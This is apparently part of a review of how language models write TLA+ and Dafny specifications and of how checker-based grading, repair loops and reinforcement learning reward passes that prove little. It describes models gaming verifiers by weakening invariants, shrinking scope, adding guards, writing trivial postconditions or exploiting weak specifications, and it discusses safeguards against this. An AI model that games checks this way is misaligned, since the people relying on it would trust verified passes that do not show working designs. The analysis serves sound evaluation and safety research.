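The group's earlier work shows how much those choices matter. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications with four styles of prompt. With one style, 8.6% of the outputs passed TLC. None passed with the other three, which the paper attributes to directory conflicts and modules that TLC couldn't find. One small model, DeepSeek r1:8b, produced a quarter of all the passes and passed on 14 of the 26 specifications. On TLA+-Bench, none of the three open-weight models the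 group tested passed on more than 1% of the specifications in the default grading.

### Clocks that do not keep time

The main lines of the reference clock are these:

```
HCini == hr \in 1..12
HCnxt == hr' = IF hr # 12 THEN hr + 1 ELSE 1
HC    == HCini /\ [][HCnxt]_hr
```

`HCini` is both the initial condition, under which the clock may start at any hour, and the invariant that TLC checks.

Suppose a language model starts the clock at 12 and forgets that the hour after 12 is 1:

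```
HCini == hr = 12
HCnxt == hr' = IF hr < 12 THEN hr + 1 ELSE 12
```

This clock has one reachable state. Its only step leads from 12 back to 12, which TLC counts as a next step, so it reports no deadlock. The invariant holds in that state, and the specification passes.

Nine of the 30 passing outputs never left their initial state. The group kept TLC's deadlock check on, so these nine presumably had a step that led back to the same state. They are certainly wrong, because the systems they were meant to describe do change state. The group had already removed from the test every reference specification with only one reachable state.

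Another nine checked only a type invariant. The clock shows how little that requires:

| Clock | May start at | Next hour | Reachable states | TLC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Any hour | One later, with 1 after 12 | 12 | Passes |
| Stopped | 12 | Still 12 | 1 | Passes |
| Frozen | Any hour | The same hour | 12 | Passes |
| Random | Any hour | Any hour | 12 | Passes |

The invariant in the reference, frozen and random clocks requires only that the hour is a number from 1 to 12. The group writes that a type invariant rules out nothing about a system's behaviour. That is slightly too strong, since a clock that went on to 13 would violate the invariant, but a clock that jumps from 3 to 9 satisfies it.

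The remaining 12 passes met the group's criteria for a *substantive* pass, which must have more than one reachable state and a property that is neither a tautology nor a pure type invariant. The group concludes that the raw 10.0% pass rate overstates what the models can do by a factor of about 2.5. This conclusion treats all 18 rejected passes alike, although the configuration file, not the language model, selects the properties. The reference clock and a perfect copy of it would both fail the criteria, because the clock's configuration file lists only a type invariant. Some of the nine passes with only a type invariant may therefore be good designs for which the benchmark had no better check. The published results apply the criteria to the models' outputs but don't report how many of the 100 references would meet them.

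The screen is also too lenient in some cases. The frozen clock never moves, but it has 12 reachable states because it may start at any hour, and it fails the screen only because of its property. The no-entry lock with timeouts has four reachable states and its property is mutual exclusion, so it would count as substantive even though no process can ever write to the file. The one-at-a-time lock would count too. The screen is a reasonable first filter, but its 4.0% figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of correct designs.

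### Replacing the invariant with TRUE

For its strictest rate, the group ran what it calls a mutation test on the 30 passes. It replaced every invariant that the configuration file names with the constant TRUE and ran TLC again. If the second run failed, the group took this as evidence that the property "genuinely constrains behavior" and counted the pass. If it also passed, the group called the original pass vacuous. Eighteen of the 30 passes had an invariant to replace, and five of those survived the test.

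Weakening an invariant cannot create a violation. TLC fails a specification if a reachable state violates an invariant, a state has no next step, a behaviour violates a temporal property, or TLC cannot evaluate a formula. None of these happened in the first run. If TRUE replaces only the check, the second run explores the same states and steps, so it finds no new deadlock or temporal violation, and every state satisfies TRUE. The second run therefore has to pass, unless it exceeds the time limit that the first run met.

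For the correct locked design with two processes, TLC finds the same eight states and no error when TRUE replaces mutual exclusion, so the test would classify the original pass as vacuous. It would do the same for any sound design with a well-chosen invariant. IBM's replacement test avoids this by choosing the constant that makes a formula harder to satisfy, and *TLA-Prover*'s mutation test alters the invariant and requires a counterexample.

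Yet five second runs did fail. The likeliest explanation is that the replacement changed more than the check. *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022) notes that a user can override a definition during model checking without editing the specification. Such an override, or an edit to the definition itself, takes effect wherever the name occurs. If the specification also uses the invariant's definition for another purpose, the second run can fail in several ways:

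| Other use of the definition | What happens when it becomes TRUE |
|---|---|
| Initial condition | TLC has no starting values and stops with an error |
| Limit on the steps or on the states to explore | The number of states grows, possibly without end |
| "If" part of another property | That property becomes harder to satisfy and may fail |

The clock belongs in the first row. Once `HCini` is TRUE, the specification no longer gives the starting hour, so TLC cannot build an initial state. All four clocks would therefore fail the second run. The test would count all four passes as meaningful, including those of the stopped clock and the random one, even though it would reject a working lock.

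This explanation is an inference from how TLC works, and the group interprets its result differently. It is unclear from the group's description whether the grading program replaces the definition or only the check, although five failures would be hard to explain if it replaced only the check. The Loyola group has released the graded outputs, and its list of public software, AI4FM's *Software and Datasets*, includes the grading program, `tla_benchmark`. Anyone can therefore rerun the five survivors and read the errors that TLC prints. If those errors are counterexamples, the explanation is wrong.

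The other 12 passes checked a temporal property and had no invariant to replace. The group scored all of them as failures by rule, so the rate could not have exceeded 18 out of 300, or 6.0%, however good the specifications were. The group describes these 12 as distinct from the 12 substantive passes, but the two sets must overlap unless some type invariants were listed as temporal properties. Of the 30 passes, nine had only a type invariant, nine had a single state, and 12 were substantive. Otherwise, at most nine of the temporal passes can be single-state ones, so at least three must be substantive. The rule therefore probably counted as failures some passes that the group's other screen had accepted.

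The group calls the 1.7% a conservative lower bound. It would be one if every survivor were a meaningful pass, but a stopped clock can also survive the test. The figure cannot serve as an upper bound either, because the test rejects some sound designs. It is most likely the share of passes in which the invariant's definition had a second use.

The 1.7% is also the low end of the range that the group presents as its main finding, an elevenfold difference between the most lenient and strictest grading. Without it, the rates run from 18.7% to 4.0%, a factor of less than five, and on the fixed set of outputs from 10.0% to 4.0%. The broader argument still holds with the smaller range, because an exact checker gives different success rates depending on what a pass requires.

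The group plans a better test that would alter the reference specification and give credit only if the check detects the change. The comparison would then involve something the language model did not write, whereas the replacement by TRUE operates entirely inside the language model's own specification.

### Passes without properties in the reference specifications

The public specifications in the benchmark have similar gaps. The group classed 146 of the 403 as models of systems and the rest as utilities. Forty-six of the system models have a single reachable state. Across all 403 specifications, 112 configuration files name no property, so a pass on one of these confirms only that the specification runs without an error or a deadlock.

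These figures are poor evidence about how engineers use TLA+. Of the 403 specifications, 224 come from the repositories of two tools, TLC and Apalache, another TLA+ checker. People who maintain a checker need many tiny specifications to test it, and one with a single state and no property may be enough. The figures matter much more to someone who collects public specifications to train or grade a language model. A program that reproduced one of the 112 without errors would be marked correct, although TLC had tested no claim about it.

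The group excluded the 46 single-state specifications from its test, arguing that every model would pass them. That seems unlikely, given how often models failed on names. Excluding them was still the right choice, because a single-state output can then be recognised as wrong. All 30 passing specifications had an invariant or a temporal property, so none of them came from the 112 configuration files without a property.

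### Mismatched names and missing results

Most of the 270 failures were unrelated to the behaviour of the design. In 174 of them, or 64%, the output was valid TLA+ but its names did not match those in the configuration file. Another 61 outputs did not parse.

The group prints one such failure, a clock specification whose steps were correct. The language model had declared a constant, `Hrs`, for the set of hours, but the configuration file gave it no value. The model had also called its main formula `Spec`, while the configuration file used the name `HC`. But the group had prompted every model to include constants and a formula called `Spec`, so at least in this example, the output failed because it followed instructions.

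Including the names in the prompt raised the pass rate from 10.0% to 18.7%. The published screens cover only the 30 default passes, so it is unknown how many of the 56 passes with the names included were vacuous.

TLC rejected few designs for their behaviour. It found a violated invariant in three outputs, a deadlock in six and a violated temporal property in none. It passed three outputs in which nothing ever changed for every one it rejected over an invariant. This ratio partly reflects how few outputs got far enough for TLC to explore them, but it should still concern anyone who treats a pass as the final check.

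The 30 passes are also a small and uneven sample. They come from at most 19 specifications, and 26 of the passes are from the easiest of the benchmark's three levels, where specifications average 17 lines. Two are from the intermediate level and two from the advanced. If the 30 were independent, a 95% interval for the share that doesn't meet the substantive bar would run from about 42% to 75%. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample includes passes by different models on the same specifications. The published screens pool the three models, so they don't show whether Claude Opus 4.5, which had the most passes, also had the most vacuous ones.

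Newer models have since superseded all three. On SysMoBench, models from 2026 do much better than those from 2025, and the same may be true on TLA+-Bench. There is no sign yet of a published run with newer models.

The closest result is from a July 1, 2026 run of a later version of the Loyola group's own model on 20 different problems. FriendliAI's *Benchmark Results (v22, 20-problem full suite)*, a copy of the model's documentation on a hosting company's site, reports that one of the 20 outputs passed TLC when the model had one attempt. Nine passed when it could correct its own errors and submit the best of five attempts. TLA+-Bench gave each model one attempt, so its rates probably understate how often a user who keeps trying would get a specification past the checker.

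The same page lists the requirements for the group's top grade in an earlier round of testing. TLC has to pass the specification, the invariant has to be non-trivial and sensitive to a mutation, and TLC has to explore at least one distinct state. The stopped clock meets the last requirement because it has exactly one distinct state.

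## Training and repair against the checker's verdict

TLA+-Bench gave each language model one attempt, so its vacuous passes arose without feedback from the checker. Many tools instead send the checker's error back to the language model and ask for a revision, and some researchers train language models with the checker's verdict as the reward. Both methods favour outputs that make the checker report a pass.

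### Four ways to remove a counterexample

Suppose a language model has written the unlocked design for two processes, and TLC has found that the run II, WI, WW, CW, CC violates mutual exclusion. The language model can fix the design by adding the missing line to `Enter`. It can weaken the property, for instance by checking only the type invariant, which CC satisfies. It can add an assumption, such as the guard that lets a process start waiting only while the other is idle. Or it can reduce the scope to one process, so that two processes can never be in the critical section at once. TLC reports no error after any of these edits, but only the first produces a working lock.

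Here the real repair takes one line, so it is no harder than the other edits. In a larger design, the other edits pass the checker more easily, because removing steps or weakening an invariant cannot cause a new invariant violation. A real repair often changes what a step does, so the model may reach new states, some of which may violate another invariant. An agent that repairs the design may therefore have to work through several new counterexamples before it gets a pass. An agent that keeps restricting the model will eventually get one unless a deadlock check or a liveness property fails.

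Training adds a second effect. In reinforcement learning, a program samples outputs from the language model, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the method in most of the training studies below, samples several outputs for the same task and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

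Suppose a model makes four attempts at the lock. One is the real repair, one adds the guard on `Start`, one weakens the property, and one fails. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73. Training therefore makes all three kinds of pass more likely, and it reinforces most the kind that the model already samples most often.

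Loopholes also give training more signal. Tan (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that a group of outputs provides no signal if they all get the same reward. If each of K outputs passes with probability p, the rewards differ with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. For groups of eight, that is about 15% when p is 2% and 94% when p is 30%. A task with a loophole that the model finds 30% of the time will therefore shape the model much more than a task it solves correctly 2% of the time.

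This argument establishes an incentive. Whether language models respond to it is an empirical question.

### Evidence from repair loops

There seems to be no published count of how often repair loops for TLA+ or Alloy models reach a pass by weakening the property, restricting the model or shrinking the scope. There are, however, loops that would allow this, some individual cases and some evidence from code verification.

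*ModelWisdom* (2026) describes a tool that uses the simplest kind of repair loop. A language model edits a TLA+ model after each error from TLC until no errors remain or the number of repairs reaches a limit. The tool keeps a history of the attempts, so a user could look for a suspicious edit, but the history doesn't affect when the loop stops.

The repair prompt in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) includes the error message and asks the language model to fix the specification "while keeping the same logic". Nothing else in the prompt guards against a repair that removes behaviour. The configuration template names one invariant, `Assertion`, and switches off TLC's deadlock check, so a lock that never lets any process enter would pass a mutual exclusion check.

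*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about design models. In this system, Claude Opus 4.6 writes a protocol for several AI agents to share resources and exchange messages, using PlusCal, a language that compiles to TLA+. TLC then checks the protocol for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, locks that nobody releases and messages that nobody reads. If TLC finds a violation, an agent edits the protocol and TLC runs again. Of 48 protocols, 30 passed on the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs.

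One repair, which Xia and colleagues published in simplified form, shows how hard it is to judge a pass without knowing the design's requirements. In the original design, a developer held the lock on a code repository while waiting for the build server, and a test runner held the build server while waiting for the repository. In the repaired version, the developer locks only the repository and the test runner locks only the build server. This removes the deadlock because neither agent needs a second lock, and it is an improvement if the second lock was unnecessary. But if the test runner needs the repository to stay unchanged during a build, the repair has dropped a requirement, and none of TLC's four checks would detect this. Having both agents take both locks in the same order would have removed the deadlock without dropping either lock.

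Xia and colleagues report this kind of drift, mainly in tasks where TLC had timed out. The repair agent may then simplify the protocol's branches until the check finishes in time, which somewhat compromises the original task. Overall, though, the verified protocols worked better. When agents followed them in simulations, 14.1% of runs got stuck, compared with 31.1% for unverified protocols, and the average share of objectives met was 82.1%, against 72.6%. Empty passes would not have produced that improvement, although some of the 48 may still be partly empty.

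Repair loops for code can also carry a repair that merely weakens the specification from one task to the next. *KBSpec* (Wang and Sun, 2026) had language models write specifications for existing Java programs. A verifier checked each program against its specification, and the system stored successful repairs for the model to consult later. The system scores a stored item by whether it helps a specification pass, so an example of weakening a *postcondition*, the part of a specification that restricts a program's result, can score as well as an example of a real correction. KBSpec produced more specifications with high completeness than the methods it was compared with, so weakening alone does not explain its passes. Weakening can also be the right repair, since a postcondition may be false of a correct program, but the verifier's pass does not show whether the weakening was justified.

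Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, removed that ambiguity by including programs known to be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs, 903 of which gave wrong answers, and had language models write a specification for each from the English requirement and the code. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed because the specification was too weak to exclude the wrong answer or described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

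### TLC as the source of reward

The Loyola group trained a language model to write TLA+ with TLC's verdict as the reward. *TLA-Prover* describes how it started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The group first trained the model on 1,053 example rows, then used GRPO for 160 steps to train it to repair broken specifications. A program graded each output in four tiers:

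| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The output is not valid TLA+ |
| Silver | The output is valid TLA+, but TLC does not pass it |
| Gold | TLC explores every reachable state and finds no violation |
| Diamond | Gold, and TLC finds a violation after a program alters the invariant |

The Diamond tier is meant to catch tautological invariants. Moving a specification from Bronze to Silver earns 0.1, from Silver to Gold 0.3 and from Gold to Diamond 0.6. A repair that takes a Bronze specification to Gold with a tautological invariant therefore earns 0.4, which is less than the 1.0 for reaching Diamond but more than the 0.1 for a serious attempt at a real property that TLC refutes.

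On 30 problems held out of training, the model reached both Gold and Diamond on nine. The group also trained a variant with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of better and worse outputs. This variant reached Gold on seven problems and Diamond on six, because one invariant did not react to the alteration. After the first stage alone, the model had reached both tiers on four problems.

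The group's figures support the claim that the finished model did not pass these nine problems with `TRUE`. The group also concludes that Gold and Diamond coincide in its main line of training and that this rules out the always-true invariant. The figures don't show that the top tier prevented the model from learning to pass with `TRUE`, because the group trained no model without that tier. The GRPO reward and the preference pairs both ranked Diamond above Gold, and the first-stage examples were all Diamond.

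The only comparison of this kind concerned the first stage. The group retrained the model on examples of at least Silver, at least Gold or only Diamond quality, and it reached Diamond on two, three and four of the 30 problems respectively. The group reports only the Diamond rate for these runs, so the results don't show whether the models trained on Gold examples wrote more tautologies.

The group's statement that a model trained only on TLC's pass "would readily learn this hack" is therefore a prediction. To test it, one could train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, rewarding one up to Gold and the other up to Diamond, and have a third party check both sets of passes for vacuity by a method that neither reward used. The group's repair training took about 1.7 hours on two GPUs, so compute is not much of an obstacle.

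### The top tier tested by hand

The program that tests for Diamond picks one of three changes at random. It negates one of the parts that "and" joins at the top of the invariant, it reverses a comparison (for example, `=` becomes `#`, which means "not equal"), or it replaces a named constant with another. TLC has to find a violation of the altered invariant. Applied by hand, these changes give the following results:

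| Invariant | Change | Result | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TRUE` | Nothing to alter | Still passes | No |
| `x = x` | `=` becomes `#` | `x # x` is false in every state | Yes |
| `TypeOK /\ (req => grant)`, where no request ever occurs | Negate the second part | Requires a request without a grant, which is false in the initial state | Yes |
| Mutual exclusion in the one-at-a-time lock | First `=` becomes `#` | Violated at IC | Yes |
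| Mutual exclusion in the no-entry lock | First `=` becomes `#` | Still passes, because no process is ever critical | No |

The second and third rows are vacuous passes that earn full credit. The formula `x = x` is always true, like `TRUE`, but it contains a comparison that the program can reverse. IBM's replacement test would expose the vacuous pass in the third row, as it does for the arbiter that never receives a request.

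Negating any part of a passing invariant always makes TLC find a violation, because every part holds in every reachable state, including the initial one. This change therefore gives credit to every passing invariant it applies to, whether or not the invariant has any content. Even `TRUE /\ TRUE` would earn Diamond, as would `TRUE` alone if the program negated it as a single part. The group's claim that `TRUE` fails by construction must therefore depend on the program leaving it unchanged.

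Reversing a comparison is a better change, as the no-entry lock shows, but unlike the replacement test, it doesn't produce a stricter formula. A violation after a reversal may therefore mean only that the new formula is absurd. The program chooses its change at random, so a vacuous specification can reach Diamond on one run and miss it on the next.

Type invariants pass the test easily. For the stopped clock, changing the upper limit on the hour from 12 to 11 produces a violation in the only reachable state, so the clock reaches Diamond. The group's own observations suggest that this matters, since most of the model's Diamond outputs follow one template, a type invariant with a simple initial condition and a few small steps, and the model solved none of the problems on communication, transactions or puzzles. The group calls the template high-reward and acknowledges that the test misses nontrivial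 invariants that specify little about the protocol. It proposes changes that strengthen the invariant instead, as the replacement test does.

### Training against a code verifier

Researchers have studied the shortcut more closely in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method can have preconditions (`requires`) that restrict its inputs and postconditions (`ensures`) that restrict its results. The verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the postconditions whenever the preconditions hold.

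In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write specifications for Dafny code and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The models exploited this reward by writing weak specifications, so the researchers added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference.

Tan's thesis at MIT covers the opposite case, in which the specification came with the task and the model wrote the code. To keep the model from changing the specification, the reward program compared the pre- and postconditions with the original and gave no reward if they differed. It also rejected `assume false` and the attribute that turns verification off. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming tasks and tested it on 265 others. A verified program earned 1, a program that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The average reward on the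 test tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1% and ended at 53.9%.

Partial credit makes the 58.1% slightly higher than the share of verified programs. That share would be 53.4% if every unverified program had compiled, so the true share is between 53.4% and 58.1%.

Tan then read the outputs for five test tasks and found that some of the reward came from the specifications. One task, Cowbell Packing, required only this of the answer:

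```
ensures result >= 0
```

In one task, the model's entire solution was `result := 0`, which Dafny correctly verified. Another task asked for the area of a farm after some land had been set aside. Its specification included a helper function that computed this area, and the model returned the helper's value. Tan classes both solutions as exploitation. The first is wrong for most inputs and its pass is vacuous, while the second is correct and the only problem is that the task did not test what Tan wanted to train.

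Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks of a wider benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description and how much the specification revealed. Filtering by these ratings kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On the new test tasks, the average reward started at 0.3%, peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%.

The thesis establishes that training raised the reward on tasks whose specifications could be satisfied without solving the problem, and that a rule against editing the specification did not prevent this when the specification was weak from the start. The fall from 53.9% to 9.7% doesn't measure how much of the first result was empty, because the filter also removed easy tasks, the new tasks came from more sources, and Tan changed the format of the answers. The five inspected tasks are also too few for an estimate.

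In a later run, the model saw the verifier's errors and had up to four attempts, and it produced verified answers for 31.1% of the filtered test tasks. Tan used a 30-billion-parameter model for this run, so the gain may come partly from its size. The repair attempts contributed little. Of the 558 attempts that failed at first in the logged training runs, only 14 later succeeded. The specification was locked, so the model had no easy way to turn a failure into a pass. In 293 of the 558, it reduced its answer to an empty or nearly empty edit, which the verifier did not accept.

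### Giving trivial specifications no reward

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, dealt with the incentive directly. Their model receives a Dafny program without annotations and has to write the specification. The reward has four parts:

| What the output achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program can extract Dafny code from it | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier accepts it | 0.30 |
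| The specification rejects known wrong results | Up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

With these parts alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, since it compiles and verifies but rejects nothing. A meaningful specification that the verifier could not prove would earn 0.20. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues set the reward to zero for trivial annotations such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, and for outputs that add `assume` statements or change the original code.

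The fourth part uses what the paper calls *spectests*. The program runs the original code on an input and records the result, and a language model proposes wrong results for the same input. For a method that returns the largest number in a list, the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 5, and wrong results might be 14, 100 and 3. One specification requires the list to be non-empty and the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts any result for an empty list, because its precondition excludes empty lists, as a guard in a TLA+ model can exclude a contested state. It rejects one of the paper's four spectests, for a total reward of 0.625. Dropping the precondition and also requiring the result to be in the list raises the total to 0.875.

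Huang and colleagues tested the fourth part by removing it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the specifications rejected an average of 17.8% of wrong results before reinforcement learning, 19.1% after training without the fourth part and 22.2% after training with all four. On this measure, rewarding verification without the spectests did not weaken the specifications, though it left them weaker than training with all four parts did. The zero reward for trivial annotations presumably stayed in force, since they describe removing only the fourth part. As with *TLA-Prover*, there is no reported run without this safeguard, so it is unknown how much the model would have weakened its specifications without it.

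Removing the reward for verification instead had the opposite effect. The specifications rejected 29.4% of wrong results, but fewer of them verified than before reinforcement learning. The model was writing strict specifications that the verifier could not prove, so each half of the reward had limited a failure that the other encouraged.

Spectests check a specification against what the code does. If the code is wrong, they treat the correct result as incorrect, and the reward favours a specification that rejects that result.

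### Verified programs without a specification

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined how much a passing program had to prove. They rebuilt another group's system, which writes programs in Dafny, verifies them and translates them into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. For each program that Dafny accepted, they checked whether it had any postcondition and whether a postcondition referred to a predicate or function in the separate specification file. The last two columns are shares of the accepted programs:

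| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | With a postcondition | Referring to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checked that they would terminate and not crash, among other things, but not that they gave the right answer.

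These figures are poor evidence that the model was looking for an easier way to pass. The example in the system's prompt has no postcondition either, only test statements that Dafny checks when the program runs, and the model copied its form. Vempaty and colleagues make this point and add that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to the specification file, so 1.9% is not the share of meaningful passes. The table does show that a 99.1% acceptance rate is possible when almost nothing has been proved about the programs.

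They also built a system that rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two benchmarks, 11.48% (124 of 1,080) and 14.82% (229 of 1,545) of its fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. A component's specification can refer to the required predicate even when that predicate is wrong. Some of these failures may instead come from the translation into Rust or from the tests.

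*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied three checks to programs with generated specifications that Verus, a verifier for Rust, had accepted. The checks looked for trivial conditions, ran each specification on known right and wrong results, and compared it logically with a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three without a warning. Some warnings may be false, because the solver can fail to prove that two specifications agree. Systems with higher acceptance rates did not consistently write more accurate specifications, which is what one would expect if looser specifications were easier to verify.

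Evidence from code only partly applies to design models. A Dafny program is the code that will run, so it cannot pass vacuously against a locked, accurate specification. But a design model only describes a system, and a language model can satisfy a locked, accurate property by describing a system that does less. In the studies above, language models exploited weak specifications, but none of the studies measured this kind of over-constraint.

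### Safeguards on the lock

The simplest safeguard is to take the property out of the language model's hands, as SysMoBench does with its separately written invariants. A second is to lock the assumptions and the scope. For the lock, the loop could edit `Enter` but not `Start`, `Leave` or the number of processes. A third is to require witnesses, states that the design must be able to reach. Here these could be WW, CI and IC. Each safeguard stops some of the edits that leave the design without a working lock:

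| Edit | Locked property | Locked `Start`, `Leave` and scope | Required witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only the type invariant | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Let a process wait only while the other is idle | No effect | Stops it | Stop it at WW |
| Model a single process | No effect | Stops it | Stop it at WW |
| Let only the first process enter | No effect | No effect | Stop it at IC |

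The last edit changes only the guard of `Enter`. The second process waits forever, but the design never deadlocks because the first process can always keep working. Action coverage also looks normal because TLC takes all three steps.

A locked property and the right witnesses stop all four edits here. The witnesses are also hard to satisfy vacuously, provided that TLC checks for deadlock and processes can't give up waiting. A design that reaches WW must then work as a lock at least on that occasion, letting one process in and keeping the other out. But somebody has to list WW in advance. Locking `Start` stops the second and third edits without such a list, but requires a model that separates the environment's steps from the mechanism's. *TraceFix* does something similar by fixing the agents, resources and channels while the repair agent edits only each agent's behaviour. That did not prevent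 the simplified branches, which are part of the behaviour.

Whoever controls the locked parts must be able to correct them. If the property is false of the correct design, a loop that cannot change the property will either run until it reaches its limit or restrict the model until the property holds. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which covers other formal languages, describes a method that allows repairs to the specification but forbids what the paper calls repair by weakening. In logic problems, a repair must keep the premises consistent and preserve the vocabulary. In planning problems, a repair may not reduce the number of goals, and it may change the number of objects only towards a number given in the problem statement.

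Rules like these take little work to apply and would catch some of the edits above. In the lock example, they would stop a loop from deleting the mutual exclusion property, and from reducing two processes to one if the requirement mentions two. They would not detect the replacement of a goal with an easier one. They would also miss the guard on `Start`, because it leaves the number of properties and processes unchanged and contradicts nothing.

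Wang, Chen and colleagues changed the stopping rule. In their loop, a second language model judges whether a specification matches the requirement, and if it judges that they match, the loop may stop even though verification failed. The judge can be wrong, and their results improved only partly. But when a loop can end only in a pass or a timeout, an agent that finds a real bug cannot report it. The equivalent for a design model would be to let the agent stop and hand over the counterexample, so that a person decides whether to change the design, the property or the assumption.
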